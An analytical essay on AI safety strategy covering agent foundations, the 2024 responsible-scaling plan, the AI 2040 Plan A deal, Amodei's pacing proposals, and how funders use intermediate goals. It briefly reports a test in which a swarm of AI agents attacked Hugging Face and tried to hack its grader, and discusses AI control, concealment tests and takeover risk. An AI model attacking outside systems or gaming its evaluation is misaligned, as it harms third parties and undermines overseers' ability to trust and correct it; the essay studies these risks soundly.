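Agent foundations is theoretical research into what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, for example about a world that contains the agent itself. Its supporters believe that nobody can reliably make a very capable AI safe without such a theory, but they have found it hard to explain why. John Wentworth, who studies how agents form abstract concepts, began *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022) by observing that a newcomer looking for the case would find scattered pieces of it and one essay written entirely in metaphor. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) fits that description. It is an imaginary conversation about people who want to reach the Moon before anyone has worked out the laws of motion.

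Wentworth's own explanation starts from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people push hard on it. He imagines engineers who want to stop a secure device from leaking secrets by radio. They make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret one, but a clever enemy may still learn something from it. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, but a leak of 0 reveals the secret, and a leak of 1 rules out 0. If the engineers instead ensure that the two signals have zero mutual information, a quantity that measures everything one signal can reveal about another, even a clever enemy can learn nothing about the secret from the leak. Wentworth wants definitions of ideas such as "agent" and "what people value" that are as robust as mutual information, so that a very powerful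 AI could pursue them without exploiting a flaw in the definition.

This gives a reason for the research but leaves most of the steps from there to lower risk unspecified. Somebody would have to find the definitions and then express them in terms of a neural network, which learns from examples and has no obvious place for a theorem. Developers would have to adopt the method even if it made their models less capable or took longer. Interpretability researchers have similar gaps, but they can test a tool on an existing model and learn from the result within weeks, while a theorist may work for years before finding out whether a definition is useful. Theorists could also learn less from partial success, since a nearly correct definition may fail under pressure just as correlation does.

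Ngo's defence of basic science applies to agent foundations at least as well as to interpretability, and the way agent foundations would reduce risk may be hard to explain because the theory that would explain it doesn't exist yet. But people whose ideas will never work can tell funders much the same thing. Funders can look for smaller signs of progress, such as whether the theorists have solved problems they set themselves earlier or whether researchers in other fields use their results. Failing that, they can use Dafoe's field-building model and count the trained mathematicians as an asset, though this would justify funding most other mathematics as well.

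Agent foundations research may also be too slow to help, even if the theory is sound. MIRI, long the main home of this research, parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024 and concentrated on policy and public communication. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built a dangerous system. A halt to AI development lasting several decades might give the theorists enough time, so how much a funder should spend on their work depends heavily on how likely the funder thinks such a halt is.

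## Plans: who does what, in what order

A funder who decides that agent foundations is worth paying for still needs a plan for who will do the research, by when, and what they will do if no halt comes in time. A complete plan specifies the actors, the order of their actions, the resources, a fallback, and a date or trigger for each action.

### What the five elements do

A hospital's plan for a power cut has all five parts. If the mains supply fails, the generator should start within ten seconds, and the duty engineer goes to check it. If it hasn't started, the nurses in intensive care switch the ventilators to batteries that last 30 minutes, while the engineer calls a firm that keeps a mobile generator 20 minutes away. Nobody knows when the power will fail, so the hospital uses a trigger instead of a date. The fallback has its own trigger and resources, and anyone can check its timings before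 a power cut. If the mobile generator were 40 minutes away, an inspector could see that the batteries would run out before it arrived.

A plan is unfinished without actors and dates, though a theory of victory can leave out the actors and a theory of impact can leave out the dates. Most of the entries on Nanda's list, for example, would read the same whether the tools arrived in 2027 or 2060. A plan for all of AI safety also needs an end state, because otherwise nobody can tell whether carrying it out would be enough. A plan that covers only part of a problem, as the hospital's does, can do without one.

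It also matters whether the people named in a plan have agreed to act. A hospital can instruct its engineer, but someone who writes a plan for a president has no such authority and also needs a plan to persuade the president.

### The plan in 2024

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, reconstructs the strategy that its writer and many colleagues were following in mid-2024. The writer had helped set out the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to stop development if its models show dangerous abilities that it can't yet handle.

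The strategy began with buying time, mainly by persuading companies to make promises of this kind. The less attractive option was for a careful company to lead the race by enough to spend many months of its lead on safety. Researchers would then develop AI systems capable enough to double or triple the pace of research, along with ways to keep those systems useful and under control. These methods could be makeshift because they only had to work on AI of that level. Finally, people would use these systems to solve the remaining technical and policy problems before anyone built far more capable AI.

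The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, and that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. It gave researchers specific jobs. They could join Anthropic to do research and gain influence in the industry. They could build tests for dangerous abilities, which a company would need in order to know when its promise applied. They could also develop alignment methods on existing models, or map out areas such as interpretability for AI systems to work on later.

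By 2026 the writer thought the promises were unlikely to hold. Other companies had adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, many of which didn't mention ending a deployment, and xAI had plausibly broken its own. Anthropic had then weakened its policy too. AI was also improving fast enough that the writer couldn't rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. None of the more ambitious research programmes, including interpretability, had had major success, and the new American administration openly opposed AI safety.

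The middle stage had gone better. Makeshift methods had worked on more capable models than some people expected, and the writer had seen no AI system pursue consistent goals of its own or deliberately sabotage a company's work. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Whether or not that counts as sabotage, the middle stage looks less secure than it did in April.

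People had specified what a company would do and what would make it do so, which is why the writer can say definitely that the promises failed. If those people had said in 2024 only that better governance would lower the risk, they could still be saying it. The last stage, by contrast, received the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise. Nobody had decided who would turn the AI's research into policy, so it is hard to say what would count as failure.

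The fallback is now in better shape than the main route. In 2024 people widely doubted that Anthropic could keep up with its rivals, let alone build a lead of six months to a year, but it is now competitive with OpenAI. The writer estimates that Anthropic employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, though some readers thought this exaggerated, especially for policy work. If the estimate is right, the fallback's requirements are roughly met, but nobody seems to have set a condition for switching to it. People moved to Anthropic one at a time, and the option the writer had called "distant" became central without anyone deciding that it should.

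The reconstruction is limited as evidence because the writer drew it up from memory two years later, and one reader thought it described the strategy of one circle of researchers rather than the whole field. Its only end state is superintelligence going well, so two people could agree that every stage had succeeded and still disagree about whether the world was safe. The writer answers no to the question in the title, partly because the American public remains sceptical of AI and most government AI safety institutes have survived.

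### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that the American government chooses well throughout, while everyone else pursues their own interests, including by trying to cheat.

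The central event is a deal between the two countries in the late 2020s. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, argues that China might sign because its leaders also worry about losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

Like the MIRI team's moratorium, the deal works by monitoring chips, so neither side has to trust the other. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing ones through sales records and searches for large data centres. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites where each country's auditors can inspect what the other is computing. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

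With the deal in place, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of those systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, once the countries are very sure the systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can stage a coup or start a war. Humans still make ordinary political decisions. Superintelligence comes afterwards, as late as 2100 if the AI systems estimate that making it safe will take that long.

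This end state is more complete than those in most theories of victory, and it is meant to last. But it requires people to permanently hand over their most dangerous weapons to machines, which conflicts with Convergence Analysis's wish to keep humanity's options open.

The plan sets this order and these dates because going too fast risks building misaligned AI, while going too slowly gives the deal time to collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A slow pace also gives a cheat time to use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed. The team calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Better algorithms would also weaken the deal, as they would any limit on data centres.

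That makes the timetable tight, because a deal signed in 2029 and completed in 2040 takes 11 years, and the secret project needs only a little more than ten. Yet according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, the two countries may extend the pause indefinitely if they haven't solved alignment. The longer they extend it, the closer a cheat comes to winning. One possible reply is that inspectors would find more of the hidden chips as the years passed, but the fallback is still weakest when alignment turns out to be hard, which is when the countries would need it.

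The fallback for a broken deal is more original. If the countries obey the agreement for some years and then start racing again, computing power will have grown ten or even a hundred times, so the race would be far faster than the one they avoided. Kokotajlo wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new chips, either with a kill switch or by attacking data centres built in third countries, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack there would be less likely to start a world war. Destroying the new chips would put both sides roughly back where they started.

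Kokotajlo does not claim that any of this is likely. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and survives. He defends the plan as the least bad option, which it could still be if the chance were even lower.

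Most objections concern the politics. A commenter on the project's announcement pointed out that American leaders would have to accept, by 2028, that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy and China policy belong together. The commenter also asked why a government that believed this would leave the technology to private companies when it could take them over. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion page *ai 2040 plan a thread* thought much of the scenario was too strange to persuade a politician, and wondered whom such documents are for.

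*Introducing Plan A* gives two good reasons for writing a detailed scenario. First, a politician with an idea about AI should have to show where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Second, governments facing a crisis tend to pick up whatever plausible plan already exists. But nobody at the AI Futures Project can carry out Plan A's main steps, so although it is written as a plan, it is only a proposal for now.

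Two of its six authors, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, have also drafted a roadmap for a worse situation, Plan C, in which there is no deal and one responsible company leads its rivals by between a month and a year. The roadmap's macro plan covers how long the company keeps building more capable systems, when it pauses, and when it lets AI run its research. Its safety strategy covers the technical work of making those systems trustworthy and getting good safety research out of them. A company could fail at either one, since it might know how to align its AI but have no lead left to do it, or it might pause for six months and learn nothing.

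The macro plan uses triggers instead of dates. Preparation ends when AI makes the company's research staff about three times as productive. The pause begins when AI systems are capable enough to manage the rest of the work themselves, and it uses up most of the company's lead. If the company can't keep such systems under control, it should pause sooner, and as a last resort it could stop and let its rivals overtake it. The plan is less settled about the ending, in which the company might share a low-overhead alignment method with its rivals, outrun them, have governments restrain them or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen concede that the most likely result of Plan C is arguably still an AI takeover.

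### Pacing the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he runs a company that can carry out part of his own plan. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm could do. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. Under "pacing", companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe.

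He proposed three steps, and said that people need not take them strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same (Singh 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

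By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had offices and computers at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. These terms followed a disagreement in which Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies choose their own evaluators. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critique from December, welcomes the access but concludes that the original promise has "not entirely survived contact with reality".

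People have still done more on this step than on any other. Its actors are known, and outsiders can compare what Anthropic promised with what METR received.

**Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve. Governments would have to help, because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel under competition law. Amodei argued that companies should set standards while they wait for laws, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

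In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles, including independent audits and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic also took two measures on its own. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable AI. Amodei's proposed law would make that wait 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

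The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as under the proposed law, would total 12 to 18 months, which roughly matches his aim. These totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers could go on using the previous model during each wait. Amodei does call the 14 days a small first step and an experiment.

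**Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei's list of possible measures, as summarised by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), starts with a ban on clearly dangerous uses and joint testing of models before release. The harder measures are a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement and a general slowdown, which he considers hardly achievable in the near future. The United States has since agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

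Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about America's lead, and this could decide whether a deal with China is possible. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the lead, and supports tighter limits on China's access to chips. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China signs because the deal takes that lead away. If Chinese leaders reason as they do in Plan A, Amodei's version gives them much less reason to agree to a general slowdown, though they might still join in banning the most dangerous uses.

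In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, which is why he wants a law. After Part 2 appeared, Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose by about 8 per cent in early trading. Investors evidently didn't expect the voluntary delays to hurt the business much, which is a small piece of evidence that the delays will cost the company little.

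Part 2 also contains what Amodei calls his theory of change, which is that a company that builds AI carefully and succeeds will push its rivals to copy its safety practices, partly because the best recruits will ask for them. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. His three steps partly make up for this weakness, since they would slow the leader as well as its followers, but only if the rivals join in.

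| | The 2024 plan | Plan A | Amodei's three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | AI companies, above all Anthropic, and safety researchers | The American and Chinese governments, and the companies they regulate | Anthropic, then other companies and democratic governments, then authoritarian ones |
| Order | Three stages, each of which needs the one before | Year by year to 2040 | Three steps in a flexible order |
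| Resources | Researchers' careers and one company's lead | Inspection equipment costing billions of dollars, which takes one to two years to develop | Access and office space for evaluators; little stated for the rest |
| Dates or triggers | Dangerous abilities in a test | Dates, and a rising ceiling on abilities | A fixed wait after each new frontier model; no deadline for coordination |
| Fallback | Win the race by a wide margin | Destroy the new chips, or extend the pause | Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI couldn't be built safely |
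| End state | None described | Aligned AI guards against war and coups while humans govern | None described |

Plan A is the most complete of these plans but the least connected to anyone who could carry it out. Amodei can start his plan himself, but he has not described the conditions under which companies could safely stop pacing themselves.

### Slowing down early to be able to brake later

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast as they could, and that some of the danger lies within the next 6 to 12 months. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance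 and risk management to brake when it matters most. He discusses measures including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

Greenblatt and Larsen's macro plan instead has a company save most of its lead for later, because more capable AI systems can do more safety research in each month of a pause. The choice between the two timings depends on how likely a late pause is to happen. If a month of slowdown at the critical moment is worth three months of slowdown now, saving the time is better only when the chance that the company or its government can stop at that moment is above one in three. Christiano's argument is strongest for people who doubt that anyone will be able to stop, and the broken promises in the 2024 plan give them some reason for doubt. A slowdown now would also give governments something definite to build, and outsiders could check whether they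 had built it.

### "Path to Victory" and the level above a plan

*Path to Victory*, a 2026 post by an organiser of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, says that AI safety has no central planner and won't get one, and so divides the work by temperament. A few people take responsibility for the whole problem and look for vital gaps that nobody is filling. Everybody else picks one thing they can do well and produces results that others can build on. All of them should review their choices at sensible intervals, without constantly changing direction, and be honest about what their work doesn't cover, because a gap that people wrongly believe is filled may be worse than one they know about.

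One commenter didn't understand what the plan was, and posted an AI model's assessment that it was one level more abstract than a plan, because someone could follow all the advice and still have no idea what to do about AI risk. The writer agreed that "meta-plan" was a more precise word, but replied that the distinction breaks down on close inspection.

The verdict is right about this post. It describes types of people but names nobody, and its advice is in no particular order. It includes no budget and gives "sensible intervals" instead of a date. The writer also prefers not to settle on one statement of the problem, so there can't be a shared end state.

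A plan can be this abstract, though, if it has actors, dates, resources and a fallback. For example, the five largest funders could agree to publish a list every January of the gaps in AI safety and who was working on each, and to fund any gap still empty in June. This scheme would also organise other people's work without including a method for aligning an AI, but it would be a plan for coordination. The writer is therefore right that one can plan at this level, and would only have to add the missing elements.

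The verdict also overrates the alternatives. It contrasts the post with a pause strategy, described as specifying "what should be done, by whom, toward what end". Many pause proposals name only "governments" as the actor. Their aim is clearer than that of *Path to Victory*, but some of them are theories of victory that name no more actors or dates than it does.

### Whether plans go out of date too quickly

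Of the criticisms of *Path to Victory*, its writer had most sympathy with the one that called it a solid plan "for the world of 2022". Every detailed plan for AI faces the objection that it is out of date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If the technology changes every few months and laws and treaties take years, a plan that depends on them may be obsolete before anyone has finished its first steps.

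The cases here partly support the objection. The 2024 plan lasted less than two years. Plan A came out in early July 2026, and by the end of that month Kokotajlo thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Detailed plans are more likely to become outdated because they rest on more assumptions. If a plan depends on four assumptions, and each has a 15 per cent chance of proving false in a given year, the chance that all four still hold is about 50 per cent after one year and about 4 per cent after five.

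A false assumption ruins a plan only if the planners have no fallback for it. Kokotajlo changed the order of events at the start and could keep most of the rest, including the inspection technology. A plan also stays usable for longer if its steps depend on triggers instead of dates. Greenblatt and Larsen's pause begins when AI reaches a certain level of ability, whether that happens in 2027 or 2032. This only works if somebody can measure that ability and act on the measurement quickly.

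The objection is weakest for work that takes a long time and would be useful under several plans. The inspection equipment in Plan A, for example, would take one to two years to develop. To have it ready for a possible deal between the two governments in 2028, engineers would have to start by 2026 or 2027, well before the governments agree to one. If they waited until the situation was clear, the equipment would come too late.

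A more radical version of the objection came from a reader of Ben Landau-Taylor's *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, who doubted that one coherent safety plan was possible or even desirable, given how complicated and uncertain the problem is. That seems right for the field as a whole, since no one can enforce a plan and the field would lose a good deal if a single plan turned out to be mistaken. But the people running each project should still have a plan, and making those plans explicit makes them easier to compare.

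Planners can also decide in advance when to abandon a plan. In 2024, the people relying on voluntary promises could have agreed to put their effort elsewhere if, by the end of 2025, no second company had made a firm commitment to halt. They would then have had to choose openly between Anthropic's lead, a campaign for laws and some other route, instead of learning in 2026 which one their colleagues had chosen for them.

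## Intermediate goals: what funders use to connect projects to the end state

The people who relied on voluntary promises in 2024 could work together without having to agree on what a safe world would look like, because they all wanted AI companies to commit to stopping if their models became too dangerous. That was an intermediate goal, narrower than preventing an AI catastrophe but broader than a single task, such as drafting one company's policy.

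Funders use intermediate goals because they can't judge in one step how much a project would contribute to an end state. No funder could estimate how much a year of work by the invented team of five, which wants to test whether models conceal what they know, would add to existential security. But a funder could estimate how much it would add to developers' ability to detect concealment, and compare the team with others working on the same problem. The funder can then estimate separately how much the risk would fall if detection improved, and use that answer for every project that serves the goal.

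### The definition and its two examples

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as one that is "more specific and directly actionable" than a high-level goal, such as reducing the existential risk from AI accidents, but less so than a particular intervention. Its examples from global health are developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines and improving literacy rates in sub-Saharan Africa.

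Developing a malaria vaccine is an intermediate goal between paying for a trial of one vaccine and ending malaria deaths, and people can study both links. A trial shows whether the vaccine prevents the disease. Health records show how many children malaria kills, so a funder can estimate the value of an effective vaccine before one exists.

The vaccine is an output and better literacy is an outcome, and goals in AI differ in the same way. "Developers detect concealment before they release a model" is a better goal for a funder than "develop a test for concealment", because researchers could develop the test without any developer using it.

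With AI, the claim that reaching an intermediate goal would lower risk rests mostly on argument, and people may not even know whether reaching it would help or harm. Suppose a funder thinks a goal has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit of reaching it is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10 of the full effect. If the funder could first find out which is true, it would pursue the goal only if it helps, and the expected benefit would be 0.55 of the full effect. Finding out therefore adds 0.45 of the full effect, four and a half times the expected benefit of pursuing the goal without knowing.

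### Open Philanthropy's three bottlenecks

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, said in 2021 that since about 2015 his team had struggled to find enough grants that met its standard, and could not spend money as fast as it wanted to. He attributed this to three bottlenecks.

One was a shortage of people who shared his team's motive. Open Philanthropy made these grants because of longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the very long-term future. Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and that far fewer had the skills and interest to work on AI governance. Most of the grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, did not hold this view and might never have heard of it.

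Grantees don't need to share a funder's philosophy if the funder can say what it wants. A chemist, for example, can develop a malaria vaccine without sharing it. But Open Philanthropy's next bottleneck was that it didn't know which intermediate goals to fund. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing the candidates with experienced people in the field, and reported very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about whether slower AI progress would lower the risk, and whether a broadly superhuman system built with something like current methods could ever be reliably aligned. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more experienced people and so more opinions.

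The last bottleneck was that he found it hard to hire outsiders to settle these questions, because researchers approach a question differently depending on whether they have the very long term in mind. For example, a funder might ask an economist to study military competition over AI, wanting to know how likely it is to end in a war that destroys civilisation. The economist might reasonably concentrate on defence budgets over the next decade.

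Meanwhile his team funded work toward the few goals it considered clearly good. These included advancing particular lines of alignment research and making more people aware of how hard it is to be highly confident that a complex AI system is safe and secure. It also paid for research on which goals to pursue, scholarships, career advice, and training for people who might later influence decisions about AI.

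### Building skills while the goals are unclear

Because it was unclear which intermediate goals were good, Muehlhauser advised longtermists to choose projects and jobs partly for what they would learn from them, build credibility over years of good work, and keep thinking about strategy. Once the goals were clearer, they might be in a position to get sensible policies adopted. He also suggested helping other thoughtful people gain the same kinds of skill.

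This approach treats a career as an option to use later. Like Dafoe's field-building model, it leaves open what people will do with their influence. Muehlhauser says people should keep studying that question in the meantime, which helps only if it gets clearer.

The advice also depends on having time. He wanted people to prepare for an "AI crunch time", when governments, leading AI companies and perhaps a few chip firms would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Someone who took the advice in 2021 has had five years to gain experience. Someone who starts a ten-year path in 2026 will finish in 2036, and a two-year crunch that also began in 2026 would have ended eight years earlier. So the advice is now much better for people who already have some standing than for people who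 have none.

He was more cautious about research into the goals themselves. Several people, including him, had tried it without making strategy much clearer. He recommended that anyone who wanted to try first study widely, talk to people with long experience, and work in a relevant part of government or at a leading AI company. Newcomers could also take on a narrow question that someone with that background had already identified as useful.

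### Whether the work was hard or neglected

One commenter, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, was surprised by this warning. They thought the work would be fairly tractable but that hardly anyone had tried it. They had looked for the basic steps that planners take in fields such as forestry and risk management, including lists of plausible goals, scenario planning and consensus-building exercises, and had seen very little. When they asked about gaps, researchers at several AI governance organisations repeatedly told them that nobody was doing this kind of policy research, or that it was some other organisation's job.

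The commenter also proposed their own goal, that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions if a crunch came. From this they derived specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. They doubted that any longtermist who looked into it would object.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree with its conclusions. Even a goal like the commenter's lacked consensus, because some people thought it harmful and others thought it wouldn't be important enough to decide anything.

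Both of them could be right. Private work is hard to build on, and outsiders can't tell whether it failed to persuade because the question was intractable or because the work was poor. But the commenter's goal was easy to find partly because it is so broad. Almost everyone wants decision-makers to decide well, so the goal gives a funder little help in choosing between a course for civil servants and a study of chip exports. The commenter partly fixed this by adding that officials need good incentives and room to act as well as knowledge. A funder could ask which of those three a particular ministry lacks, and fund work to provide it.

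### A survey of 107 people

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger attempt. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47 per cent) replied. The questions covered how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, what other goals they would suggest, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

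Respondents also described their own "theory of victory", which Rethink Priorities defined as the main, high-level "plan" they would propose for humanity to manage transformative AI and achieve long-lasting good outcomes. An answer doesn't need to name actors, dates or a fallback. These answers are useful alongside the 53 ratings because two people can want the same goal for incompatible reasons. One might support monitoring AI chips to prepare for a worldwide halt, and another to help one country stay ahead.

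The survey did less for public debate than it could have, because its announcement contains the questions but none of the answers. Rethink Priorities put a summary of the results in a shared folder and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing the information. People had to request access at first, but Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, while keeping the policy. It told readers that it did this partly because it had changed its mind about the risks and benefits, and partly because it had reached the limit on how many people it could add individually. The 53 ratings may have helped funders, but an applicant who reads only the announcement can't learn which goals the field favours.

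The ratings would have had limits even if they had been public. Rethink Priorities chose people who already worked on or followed the subject, and more than half of them didn't reply. Those who did reply answered just before ChatGPT changed what the public and governments thought about AI. Agreement among them would also have been only indirect evidence that a goal was good. Muehlhauser had written that Open Philanthropy didn't need experts to agree before it spent heavily on a goal, though he expected agreement and clarity to go together.

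### Goals that suit several visions

A funder can also look for goals that would be good under many different views of how the transition to advanced AI should go. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did this with their nine strategic visions. The visions differ in how much governments get involved, whether AI development happens in one place or many, and how the great powers treat one another. Delaney and colleagues subjectively rate each vision's feasibility and its effect on the severe risks they focus on.

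They argue that views on a few uncertain facts, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power, largely determine which vision people prefer, and that this vision then determines which policy objectives people should want. Two people may therefore disagree about a law only because one expects slow progress and the other expects superintelligence within three years.

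Better cybersecurity at AI companies is one objective that is desirable under almost all nine visions, despite their differences. An international halt is weaker if someone can steal an advanced model and keep using it, and a country that wants to lead gains less from its work if rivals can copy it. A larger American lead over China, by contrast, looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

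Suppose a funder values better cybersecurity at 3 points whichever vision is right. It values a larger American lead at 10 points if the United States ought to lead, and at −5 if safety depends on a balance. If it thinks the two visions equally likely, the lead is worth 2.5 points (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5), so cybersecurity is the better choice. If it is 70 per cent confident that the United States ought to lead, the lead is worth 5.5 points and is the better choice. Goals that suit every vision are therefore best for funders who are unsure, while a funder with good reason to be confident in one vision may do better with a goal that suits only that vision.

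Wide agreement can also mean that somebody else will pay. AI companies lose money when rivals steal their models, so they will buy some security themselves, though probably not enough to stop a determined state. A philanthropic funder should ask what its grant would add to the companies' own spending.

The number of visions a goal has to suit varies between sources. An earlier series, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, covers 15, each with its own theory of victory and recommended actions. Whether a goal is robust depends on the end state it is meant to serve. *AI preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, selects twenty policy options that perform well across all five of its scenarios, after judging their urgency, political tractability and difficulty. But the options are meant to strengthen Europe's strategic position, and one of their three aims is to make Europe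 more competitive. A policy could serve that aim in all five scenarios and still speed up a race between AI developers. Anyone who borrows a robust goal should therefore check that they want the same end state.

### What funders ask applicants

Funders influence which goals people pursue partly through the questions they ask applicants. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The funder had become Coefficient Giving by the time its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments, and set out the project's criteria in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

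The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. Its question in the table comes from the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*. The fund has since replaced that form, but its 2026 rules still require a distinct "plan for impact" for each project. Longview runs a fund for donors who don't want to investigate each organisation themselves.

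| Funder | Key wording | Kind of account it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Applicants may have to "connect your proposal to these motivations" | A theory of impact |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | "Are the proposed activities to be funded justified by this theory of change?" | A theory of change that continues as far as a reduction in catastrophic risk |
| AISI, Alignment Project | "pathways for impact", with deliverables and a timeline | A plan, and the part of a theory of impact that covers who will use the results |
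| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A "plan for improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing" | A very short theory of change, and a plan for the money |
| Longview | "Does the project have a legible theory of change?" | A theory of change that other people can follow |

The same team would have to write a different application for each funder. For Coefficient Giving, the five people would have to argue that their concealment test could make a catastrophe less likely, and that a year of their work follows from that argument. For the Alignment Project, they would have to say when the test would be ready and how they would share their findings or put them into practice. They could name a developer willing to try the test, without showing that the developer would ever hold back a model because of it.

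In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's older application form, the question headed "plan" is about humanity's long-term prospects, and the actual planning comes in the questions about money. Applicants provide a one-page budget and say how confident they are in it, with percentages if possible. They also explain what they would change if they received, say, half of what they requested. This amounts to a fallback plan, which many longer AI safety strategies lack.

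Longview's word "legible" rules out the unwritten theory of change that Owen Cotton-Barratt defended, since Longview would have nothing to show its donors.

### Who argues for the goal

Going by the wording in the table, no funder asks applicants to describe an end state. That is reasonable, because five people with a year's funding can't be responsible for a theory of victory. But somebody else then has to explain why reaching the intermediate goal would make the world safe, or at least safer.

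Funders of technical work often make part of this connection themselves. Open Philanthropy's two "motivations" were to find safety techniques for AI agents of nearly human ability, and to find techniques that would still work on superintelligence. It then listed 21 research areas and marked its favourites. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. These are intermediate goals by the survey's definition. An applicant who accepts one of them only needs to argue that the project would advance it.

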